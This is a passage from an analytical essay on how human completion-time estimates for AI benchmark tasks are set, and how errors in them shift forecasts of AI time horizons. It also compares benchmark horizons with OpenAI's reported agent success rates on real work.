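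One attempt is also poor evidence about which method was best. The estimate from records was closest to the actual 220 hours, at 300, and the experts' estimate was furthest away, at 80. But a faster expert might have finished in 100 hours, which would have made the experts' estimate the closest. Barry recalled hearing that, on some METR tasks with both an estimate and a baseline time, only 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the baseliners' average time. That is compatible with METR's finding of 80% within a factor of four. If estimates are as accurate as METR found and only one person has attempted each task, about 57% of them should fall within a factor of three of that person's time, partly because the time one person takes also varies.

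### Choosing which tasks to pay for

Paid attempts are most useful when they also supply a correction factor for the tasks that nobody attempts. Given METR's figures for the accuracy of estimates and attempts, one attempt at each of four different tasks would usually show the error shared by all the estimates to within a factor of 2.4, and one attempt at each of sixteen would narrow this to about 1.6. Four attempts at the same task would show it only to within a factor of 4.4, because the evaluator couldn't tell a shared error from a mistake about that one task.

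Sixteen baselines of 200 hours each would be very expensive. At an assumed $250 an hour for a specialist, the single attempt of 220 hours costs $55,000. Most evaluators will therefore have to choose a few tasks where the gap between the anchors is wide and also matters to the result.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours, and three tasks whose estimated times could each be wrong by a factor of 3.1 either way. METR's curve, with its average slope, gives these chances of success at the two ends of each range:

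| Estimated time | Range | Expected chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.6 to 16 hours | 97% to 83% |
| 149 hours | 48 to 462 hours | 65% to 21% |
| 2,000 hours | 645 to 6,200 hours | 17% to 3% |

The model should nearly always finish the 5-hour task and nearly always fail the 2,000-hour one, even if the estimates are badly wrong. But the interpretation of its result on the 149-hour task depends heavily on whether the true time is 48 hours or 462. The baselining budget should therefore go mostly to tasks near the horizons of the models under test and, among those, to the ones whose anchors disagree most.

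The evaluator should still choose some of the tasks for the paid experts at random. Tasks whose estimates disagree widely tend to have confusing descriptions or unusual requirements, so a correction factor based only on them might not apply to other tasks.

#### Who the experts should be

Long tasks often need specialists, who may be faster than the people who set the times for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler says that using stronger baseliners on harder tasks may introduce bias, but that this can't be tested without more data from METR.

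An evaluator can check for this by also giving the specialists one or two of the shorter tasks. Suppose they take 6 hours on a task that took contractors 9. The ratio is 1.5, so the specialist's 220 hours would correspond to about 330 contractor hours. The true ratio on the long task may well be higher, because specialist knowledge can prevent weeks of work on a bad approach, and there is little chance of that on a 6-hour task.

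The pay scheme matters as much as the choice of experts, since METR's scheme gave some baseliners a reason to give up early. An hourly wage with a large bonus for finishing would give people a reason to continue after a bad week. A bonus for speed is riskier on a long task, because someone who falls behind early has less reason to continue.

### Timing part of the work

When 220 hours is too expensive, an evaluator can buy a smaller piece of evidence. Each of the available shortcuts has its own bias.

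#### The first stage only

Suppose we estimated that the first stage of the project would take 20 of the 138 hours, and an expert takes 32. Scaling the whole estimate by the same factor of 1.6 gives 221 hours. But if the expert spent the extra 12 hours learning the field, which only has to happen once, the total is 150.

Even if the first stage was harder than expected, the later ones may not be. If the logarithms of the overruns on different stages have a correlation of 0.3 and similar spreads, an overrun of 1.6 on the first predicts 1.6^0.3, or about 1.15, on the others. The total is then about 168 hours. The same 32 hours of work can therefore support estimates from 150 to 221 hours, depending on why the first stage took so long. Asking the expert to note every half hour what they were doing would narrow that range with little extra effort.

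Timing only the first stage also misses faults that appear later. An expert may finish a design in 20 hours that looks fine but turns out, in the sixth week, to be too slow for the real data. The time for a full attempt would include repairing it. The shortcut's estimate therefore tends to be too high when setup takes up most of the first stage, and too low when most of the difficulty comes from making the parts work together.

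#### A shorter version

An evaluator can also time an expert on a smaller version of the task. Suppose the full task is to build a tool with 20 commands, and an expert builds a version with four commands in 40 hours. Multiplying by five gives 200 hours, but this counts the work of designing the shared code five times.

A better method is to have the same expert continue to eight commands and record the time again. If that takes 60 hours in total, the four extra commands took 20 hours, or five each. At that rate, all eight commands took 40 hours, which leaves about 20 for the shared work. The full tool, with 20 commands, should then take 20 + 20 × 5, or 120 hours. Having a second person build the eight-command version would work much less well, because the difference in speed between the two people could affect the time more than the extra commands do.

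This estimate is still likely to be low, because the twentieth command has to work with nineteen others, while the fifth has to work with only four. The expert may also get faster with practice, which would reduce the hours per command. If the hours per command are already rising between the fourth and the eighth, a straight line is clearly wrong.

Lowering the pass mark shortens a task too, but the recorded time gives little information about how long the last few tests would take.

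#### People who use AI

Letting the expert use AI makes an attempt cheaper and closer to how people now work. The recorded time will usually be lower than the unaided time, so it is best treated as a lower limit. With weaker tools it may not be a lower limit, since the developers in METR's early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

Converting a time recorded with AI help into unaided hours requires the ratio between the two, which hardly anyone has measured for long tasks. The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot study compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so multiplying a time recorded with Fable 5 by 1.8 wouldn't give a person's unaided time. A third group working on the same script without AI would have provided the ratio for that task.

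On a long project, a person might give an AI model instructions for ten minutes and come back the next morning. An evaluator should record both the person's active hours and the hours the AI ran, since the active hours alone could make a large project look like an afternoon's work.

These AI-assisted times need a label to distinguish them from unaided ones. *WeirdML Time Horizons* warns against comparing its human times directly with METR's, partly because AI use differs between the two.

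#### Times from testing the task

Before using a task, evaluators normally have someone work through it to check that nothing is broken. METR uses the times from these quality-assurance runs for some tasks that lack reliable human times. The runs cost nothing extra, but the time may be too short if the tester has seen the solution or talked to the task's author, or too long if the tester loses hours to faults that the evaluator then repairs. If the evaluator logs the tester's prior knowledge and the time lost to faults, the run can serve as a rough substitute for a paid attempt.

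### Signs of a bad anchor

Some warning signs are visible in the anchors themselves. If a third of a set's tasks have estimates of exactly 40 hours, the estimators were probably thinking in working weeks. An estimate with no list of what the work includes is hard to correct later. If three anchors agree closely, the evaluator should check whether they all came from the same old project before treating the agreement as evidence that the estimates are accurate.

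AI results can also point to a bad anchor. Liu and colleagues inferred difficulty from model results, and it closely tracked human time, so a task far from the fitted line may have the wrong number of hours. If models solve a supposed 200-hour task about as often as they solve 10-hour tasks, someone should look at it again.

But the evaluator shouldn't simply change the 200 hours to 10, because the task may take a person 200 hours and still be easy for AI. Correcting every outlier to fit the line would also exaggerate how well human time predicts AI success. It is safer to use AI results only to decide which anchors to recheck, to recheck some tasks near the line too, and to hide the AI results from the people rechecking.

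Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots whenever a set of tasks grows to include longer ones. Plotting difficulty against human time, with measured and estimated times in different colours, would show whether the estimated tasks lie mostly on one side of the measured ones. If tasks estimated at 30 hours are consistently easier for AI than tasks measured at 30 hours, the estimates are probably too long.

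This comparison works only where the two groups overlap. Most times at the long end are estimates, so a bend in the curve there could come from a real change in difficulty or from the switch to estimates. Distinguishing between these causes requires a few measured times at that length.

### What to publish for each task

A single number of hours hides nearly everything a reader would need to judge it. For the invented project, a usable entry might look like this:

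| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference worker | Engineer with five years' experience, new to the project, no AI |
| Finished when | The program passes every hidden test |
| Sum of subtasks | 138 hours, with three of ten pieces timed |
| Experts | 80 hours, median of four people who hadn't seen a solution |
| Records | 300 hours, from one finished project's timesheets |
| Paid attempts | One person started and finished, in 220 hours |
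| Combined estimate | 182 hours, with an 80% range of 83 to 400 |
| Method | Geometric mean weighted by precision, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the three estimates |
| AI results | Nobody involved had seen any |

Readers can use this entry to redo the calculation without the records if they distrust them, or with a correlation of 0.8 if they think that value is right.

The same conventions should apply to every task in a set. METR acknowledges that different choices about human times could change its horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and says that "the most important thing was to be consistent". Dropping failed attempts on short tasks but counting them on long ones would inflate the long tasks' times relative to the short ones, and horizons would appear to grow faster than they did.

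Evaluators should publish the number of people who failed even if their own method doesn't use it, because other researchers may need it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing an AI's success rate with people's at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50% or 80% threshold. If only a third of qualified people finish a 200-hour task, an AI that finishes it 40% of the time is more reliable than they are, but the task would still be beyond the AI's 50% horizon.

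## What errors in the estimates do to forecasts

To predict when AI will be able to do a given amount of work, such as a month's, forecasters fit a trend to the time horizons of successive models and extend it to that length. If the task lengths are wrong, the predicted date will usually be wrong too, but how far off it is depends on whether the error is the same at every length.

METR's latest trend, for example, comes from TH2, where many task lengths are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. Going from 27 hours to 200, or five weeks of full-time work, takes log₂(200/27), or 2.9, doublings. If the trend continues, that will take about 10 months, and the horizon will reach 200 hours in July 2027. With a doubling time at either end of the interval, the date would be March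 or November 2027.

### The same error at every length

Suppose every estimate is k times the true length. Every horizon is then k times too long, but the trend keeps its slope. Models need log₂(k) more doublings to reach the target, so the date moves by

D × log₂(k)

where D is the doubling time. If the estimates are 2.3 times too long, models need 1.2 more doublings, which take 4.3 months. A horizon of 200 hours would then arrive in late November 2027. If the estimates are too short by the same factor, it would arrive in March.

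This kind of error mattered more when progress was slower. At METR's original figure of 7 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error moves the forecast date by 8.4 months. METR's researchers pointed out in 2025 that even a tenfold error would change a forecast by only about two years. At the current rate, a tenfold error would change it by about one year.

The choice of reference worker has a similar effect. METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than a professional who already knows the project would need. If that professional worked five times as fast at tasks of every length, the forecast date for AI doing 200 hours of their work would be about 8 months later. The speed advantage probably shrinks on long projects, so the actual delay should be smaller.

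A constant error can also cancel out. Suppose a company wants to know when AI could do a project that its engineers estimate at 200 hours. If the engineers overestimate by the same factor as the people who set METR's task lengths, the error doesn't change the forecast date. It does change the date when the target length comes from another source, such as a timesheet or the number of working hours in a month.

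### An error that grows with length

Now suppose that estimated time is proportional to true time raised to a power γ. Each doubling of true length then adds γ doublings to the estimated length, so

true doubling time = γ × apparent doubling time

With γ at 1.2, a task that is actually ten times as long gets an estimate 16 times as long, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a true one of 4.3. Here the slope of the trend is wrong, so the error in the forecast date grows with the distance to the target. The table gives the months needed to reach three targets from a measured horizon of 27 hours.

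| Target | No error | Every estimate 2.3 times too long | γ = 1.2, estimates correct at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 34 | 39 | 45 |

If estimators underestimate long tasks, as people often do, γ is below 1 and progress is faster than it looks. For the expert in the earlier example whose longer estimates needed larger corrections, the fitted line had a slope of 1.13, so γ is 1/1.13, or 0.88. An apparent doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 3.2 months.

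Values of γ as high as 1.2 are realistic. Language models estimated the human times for the WeirdML benchmark. Correcting those times to match the author's guesses for three problems lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7. If those guesses are right, γ for the language models' estimates is about 1.2.

#### A fixed number of missing minutes

On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of under 3 months, compared with about 7 months on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the annotators' time estimates, which left out the time needed to get to know the code.

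A rough calculation supports them. Suppose getting to know the code adds half an hour to every problem. Between a problem listed at 3.9 minutes and one listed at 2 hours, the listed time rises by a factor of 31 and the real time by only 4.4. The listed time therefore doubles 4.9 times while the real time doubles 2.1 times, so a true doubling time of 7 months would look like about 3 months. The half-hour figure comes from only six timed problems, and companies may also have trained their models on similar ones, so the close match is partly luck.

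A missing half-hour hardly matters on a 30-hour task. This kind of error therefore makes progress look too fast on short tasks and about right on long ones, so anyone who extends the early trend will forecast a date that is too early.

#### Switching from measured to estimated times

The trend can also bend where one kind of anchor replaces another. Suppose tasks under eight hours have correct, measured times, while longer tasks have estimates that are double the true time. As models move from the first group to the second, the error adds one false doubling to their horizons. If the true doubling time is 4 months, the chart would show four doublings instead of three in the year when models cross eight hours, making the doubling time appear to be 3 months.

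In TH1.1, most of the tasks above eight hours have only estimated times, and the best models reached that length in early 2026. Some of the recent acceleration could therefore come from errors in the estimates, though if the estimates for these long tasks are too short, they would instead hide some real progress.

### How well the measured trend holds up

ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend under different assumptions about METR's human times, for example by allowing for the small number of attempts and for failures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change in a doubling time of 3.6 months would move the 200-hour date by about a month.

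The horizons themselves were less stable, but most of that instability shifts forecast dates by a constant amount. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings the dates forward by 1.3 to 2 months. Even if the oldest models had gained 28% and the newest 47%, that would add only a fifth of a doubling to the roughly 14 doublings since 2019.

METR may have used stronger baseliners on harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Suppose specialists finish in 200 hours what would take METR's usual contractors 300, while nobody has an advantage on a one-hour task. Then γ is about 0.93, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months is really 3.3 months. This bias makes AI progress look slower than it is. Varying the recorded times at random can't reveal it, because it affects all the long tasks in the same direction.

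#### Choices in fitting the curve

METR's statistical review found larger effects, mainly on the newest models. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The standard fit can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. As an experiment, the reviewer changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard method gives great weight to failures on tasks that should be easy, so a few of them flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

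Cutting every model's horizon by 35% would delay the forecast date for a 200-hour horizon by about two months. But the review found that correcting for noise in the task lengths lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30% and made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. A correction that applies only to the newest models also slows the estimated growth. If horizons seem to double every 4 months, they grow eightfold in a year. Lowering the horizon at the end of that year by 30% reduces the growth to 5.6 times, or a doubling time of 4.8 months.

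Mistakes in the analysis can have similar effects. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop moves a forecast by just over a month, which is small compared with the effect of uncertainty in the task lengths.

#### The shape of the trend

Moss fitted four different trends to METR's TH1.1 data. They described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

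Whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking matters little for near targets. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon reaches 200 hours in 9.4 months, compared with 10.4 months if the doubling time stays constant. It reaches 2,000 hours in 17 months instead of 22, and 20,000 hours in 23 months instead of 34. After 36 months it is infinite, because the shrinking doubling times add up to 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. Nobody can tell from the data so far whether the reduction is 10% or zero, so a forecast for projects of ten working years (20,000 hours) depends mostly on what the forecaster already believed.

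Nguyen and Fithian give another reason why growth could change beyond the tested range. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, though their statistical models don't use release dates. But a horizon depends on both a model's ability and the curve that converts difficulty into hours. If ability keeps rising at the same rate and each doubling of task length beyond 27 hours adds half as much difficulty as before, the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, and models reach 200 hours in 5 months. If each doubling adds twice as much difficulty, reaching 200 hours takes 21 months. Perfect measurements of human times wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

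Nguyen and Fithian also propose a chart that avoids some of the problem. For each of several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, it plots a model's chance of success against its release date. A forecaster could extend the 16-hour line to predict when models will succeed 90% of the time on tasks of that length. That forecast requires accurate times only for tasks near 16 hours, but it gives no date for a month-long project.

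#### Agreement with other benchmarks

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. This agreement is some evidence that errors in any one set of times don't matter much, but weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. A critic writing in Transformer objected that annotators guessed many of the times in those fields too, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that companies train their models on all of these benchmarks. If annotators in every field tend to exaggerate the length of long tasks, γ will be above 1 everywhere, and all the trends will be too fast.

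But the objection doesn't show that the trends are wrong. A benchmark with measured times in one more field would be better evidence than several with guessed times.

### Comparing models with people at each length

A forecaster predicting when AI will match people has to choose a success rate as well as a task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's baseliners, rather than a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. The model is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

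If h is the 50% horizon and s the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, the crossing point t satisfies

log₂(t) = (s_AI × log₂(h_AI) − s_human × log₂(h_human)) / (s_AI − s_human)

METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a fitted success rate of 22% at 16 hours, which makes their slope about 0.37. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If GPT-5's curve has METR's average slope of 0.6, it crosses the baseliners' curve at 4.5 hours, as the post also reports.

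This measure doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A simple exponential forecast put month-long tasks at December 2026 on this measure and November 2030 on METR's.

The post has a good argument for the change. Extending the baseliners' curve to one month gives a success rate of about 3%. If people nearly always fail tasks that long, it is strange to call AI less capable than people because it succeeds on less than half of them. But the 3% is extrapolated from people who tried tasks of less than a day, under a pay scheme that encouraged some of them to give up. If they had reached the eight-hour horizon that their paid hours would suggest, and the slope of their curve were the same, GPT-5's crossing point would fall from 4.5 hours to about 18 minutes.

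The measure is also unstable when the two slopes are close, because the formula divides by their difference. If GPT-5's horizon stayed the same but its slope fell to 0.45, the crossing point would rise to 16 hours. At 0.40 it would be about 450 hours, and at 0.37 the curves would never cross. A follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, reports a horizon of more than 800,000 years for a real model. The figure is that large because the model's fitted curve had become almost parallel to the baseliners', so it should not be read as a task length.

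The forecast date for AI overtaking people at every task length moves much less. The original post fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, which gave September 2026 with METR's baseliners. Raising people's assumed success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027. In the follow-up, a stronger baseline moved the date from early to late 2026.

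Those dates are stable mainly because the fitted curve is so steep by then that even a large change in the baseline moves them by only a few months. That steepness is an assumption. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, which broadly fits the forecast for such work. The finding does not cover month-long tasks, which the post's baseliners never tried. A forecaster could use this measure within the range where people have made well-paid attempts, and should quote the success rates of both the model and the people.

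### How earlier extrapolations turned out

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because recent progress seemed faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 5, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and instead guessed over 100 hours for tasks like those in METR's suite. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Cotra no longer found it very plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

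METR's November figure was 27 hours, much closer to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. That doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the 27 hours comes from new and harder tasks, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks to measure the true figure.

The estimates from the two suites don't form a smooth trend, however. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months, models would have reached 50 to 75 hours between September and November. METR's review also gives a more cautious estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and corrects for noise in their lengths. Doubling that at the same rate gives 22 to 33 hours. So the 12-hour figure may have been too high, and the revision in March may have reflected an error in the scale. Alternatively, the new tasks may be harder than old tasks rated at the same length. Running some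 older models on the new tasks, or newer models on the old tasks, would help separate the two explanations.

#### Using recent progress or the whole record

The period used to estimate the doubling time can matter as much as the anchor. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, the historical rate gives a horizon of 11 hours by November 20, 2026, and the 2025 rate gives 25 hours, close to METR's 27.

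Predictions of faster progress have also been wrong. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 because of much larger training runs. No model passed 8 hours on METR's chart until Claude Opus 4.6, about six months later.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the release of TH1.1, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months. The author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' computing spending. METR's November figure is also 3.6 months, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then.

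Forecasters have generally predicted slower AI progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd's own projections of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. These results cover one period of fast progress, so they don't show that forecasts will be too slow in the next period, but they are a reason not to treat the long-run trend as the cautious middle estimate.

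#### What moved one group's dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Two of the reasons were that he cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of the switch to TH1.1, and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one.

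Their full model is more complicated, but a plain exponential is enough to compare the two changes. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast about 6 months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, about twelve doublings below three working years, so shortening each doubling by 1.5 months moves the forecast 18 months earlier. For a target that far away, a modest error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more than a threefold error in the required horizon.

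### Which anchors can support a date

When evaluators use an anchor to set the lengths of the tasks they test models on, an error that grows with length distorts the trend. When forecasters use one to set the length of the target project, only the size of the error matters. The table shows how far some of the errors discussed earlier would move a forecast date if they affected only the target, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

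| Anchor for the target | Possible error or range | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of subtasks | A missing third of the work, so 1.5 times too short | 2 months |
| Expert estimate | A factor of four either way | 7 months either way |
| Judgement about a finished program | gotree's range of 2 to 17 weeks | 11 months from end to end |
| Model-relative scale | Two plausible conversion lines, 6.5 times apart | 10 months from end to end |

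Sums of subtask times are probably the best basis for a target of one to three months, if people have timed the most uncertain pieces. They are less suitable for assigning lengths to every task in a suite, because timing the pieces of dozens of projects would cost too much. Forecasters who base a date on these sums should also state how far the project divides into independent pieces.

Experts can estimate the length of every task in a suite, so most forecasts for long tasks will rest on their judgement. An evaluator who has measured times for a few of the tasks can find γ and correct the trend, but only over the range of lengths that people have attempted. I would trust such a forecast for one or two doublings in length beyond the longest measured task, with several months' error either way.

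Language models' estimates are riskier for forecasting because their range was too narrow on SWE-bench Verified, which means a γ below 1, but probably too wide on WeirdML, which would mean a γ above 1. If γ could be from 0.8 to 1.2 and the estimates are right at 27 hours, a horizon of 2,000 hours is 18 to 27 months away, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

Records of finished projects are more useful for setting a forecast's target than for measuring the trend. Good timesheets can show that a certain kind of project took a company's staff 700 hours, and a forecaster can look up when the trend reaches that figure. But few projects have both reliable hours and results from many AI models, so forecasters can't yet derive a trend from records alone. Where the record gives only the size of a program, the human time is a guess, and the range of estimates for gotree is by itself enough to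 make the forecast date uncertain by nearly a year.

A forecaster can use a model-relative scale to predict a date without human times, by extending the trend in ability until it reaches the difficulty of a chosen set of tasks. This works best for tasks that some models already solve occasionally, because their difficulty is fairly well known. The method requires ability to rise steadily in the scale's units, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can't give a rate of progress, only a ranking. Converting the result into months of human work brings back the errors in the human times.

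None of the four anchors can be used to predict when a model will solve a particular unsolved problem. An expert's guess that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the predicted date by a year, and the problem may have no solution.

For broader milestones, choosing the target time horizon may be harder than estimating the trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, so going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as one doubling. This method needs no task lengths, but it requires measuring the speed-up, which developers can misjudge. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought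 AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

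## Whether estimated difficulty predicts unsupervised work

A model with a time horizon of 100 hours completes about half of the 100-hour tasks in a test suite, but an employer wants to know whether it can do 100 hours of an employee's work unsupervised. Test tasks usually have a written goal, all the necessary files and a program that checks the answer, while real work often lacks all three. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing success rates for the work its researchers give to coding agents, which allows a rough comparison between test tasks and real work.

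### How OpenAI's agents do on real work

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether researchers' requests to their agents succeeded. OpenAI used estimated rather than measured human completion times to rate difficulty, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

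In November OpenAI published a follow-up under the same main title, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are enough to work out a rough time horizon. The geometric middles of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and METR's curve can pass through both points for each month:

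| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they lie far below both bands. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16.

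OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved. The effect could be large, because success depends on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That 21-point rise is nearly as large as the increase OpenAI found for tasks of two to four hours.

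Delegation can also hide progress, because people may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down. Researchers still keep some work mostly for themselves, such as high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data. A success rate on delegated tasks therefore can't show how agents would do on everything a researcher does.

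Delegating tasks at a 46% success rate also saves less labour than it seems, because someone has to check which tasks failed. If a three-hour task takes half an hour to check, and a failed attempt saves nothing, delegating it saves an average of 0.46 × 3 − 0.5 hours, or about 53 minutes.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable. Three days after OpenAI's November report, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, quantified the difference. Naam had already argued for scepticism about rapid self-improvement by AI in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

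Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with company data. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in AI 2027, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress, were too high by factors of 111 and 114. Naam also found the gap was growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

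For the best models on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 9. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two bands above imply.

Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI isn't yet significantly accelerating AI research and development from end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Both findings fit a horizon of 9 minutes, but they would also fit one of several hours. Even when agents do long tasks well, a research programme can stay slow if people still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

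Naam argues that benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with clear-cut tasks that lack the messiness of real work. This probably explains part of the gap, but some of it comes from how Naam measured it.

#### The conversion

Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, whereas METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models in November is a 50% horizon. With METR's average slope, the matching 80% horizon is about 5.5 hours. Naam's conversion therefore gives a horizon about five times as long as METR's tests would, even though METR tested later models. Using 5.5 hours instead reduces the gap from a factor of 133 to about 27 for OpenAI, and from 177 to about 36 for Google. Naam has responded to the objection that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, but this part of the gap comes from an error in converting one benchmark into another and isn't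 evidence about real work.

#### The success rate

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's October figures. The ratio changes because success rates fall more slowly with length on OpenAI's tasks, where each doubling of estimated time lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46, compared with 0.6 on METR's. With a curve that flat, the agents must be failing many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. The difference between monitoring and serving code fits this explanation.

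Naam's implied horizons of 9 and 12 minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time people take is a poor predictor of difficulty. If the same is true of company tasks, a small error in the success rates could change a horizon from 10 minutes to 25.

### What could explain the rest of the gap

Ordinary errors in human times are still too small to explain a factor of 12 at 50% success, or about 30 at 80%. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a shared error changed METR's horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

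#### Different reference workers

OpenAI's September report describes the reference worker only as "a human". If the estimates are for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, they are much shorter than METR's times would be for the same work. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a job that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours, which isn't far below METR's 5.5 hours.

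This may be the most important explanation, and OpenAI could test it easily by having contractors do a few of its short tasks. But METR's ratio comes mostly from very short jobs, so it would explain less of the difference at 50% success, where the tasks take over two hours.

#### Different definitions of success

METR counts a run as a success if a program accepts the result. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge success, and its November figures count only tasks completed without intervention. People may intervene because an agent is stuck, but also because they have changed their minds or don't want to wait, so some of the tasks they intervened in would have succeeded anyway. Suppose agents complete 35% of tasks without intervention and another 35% with it. If no one had intervened, they would have completed between 35% and 70%.

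OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person directs the work, such a system can be useful on a three-day task and still have an unsupervised horizon of a few hours.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could shift the success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier judges 100 tasks, finds 46 successes, and sets aside another 50 as uncertain. The true success rate across all 150 tasks could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The tasks set aside probably include many with vague goals, which test suites also lack. OpenAI's data may therefore understate how much harder messy work is.

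#### Impossible tasks

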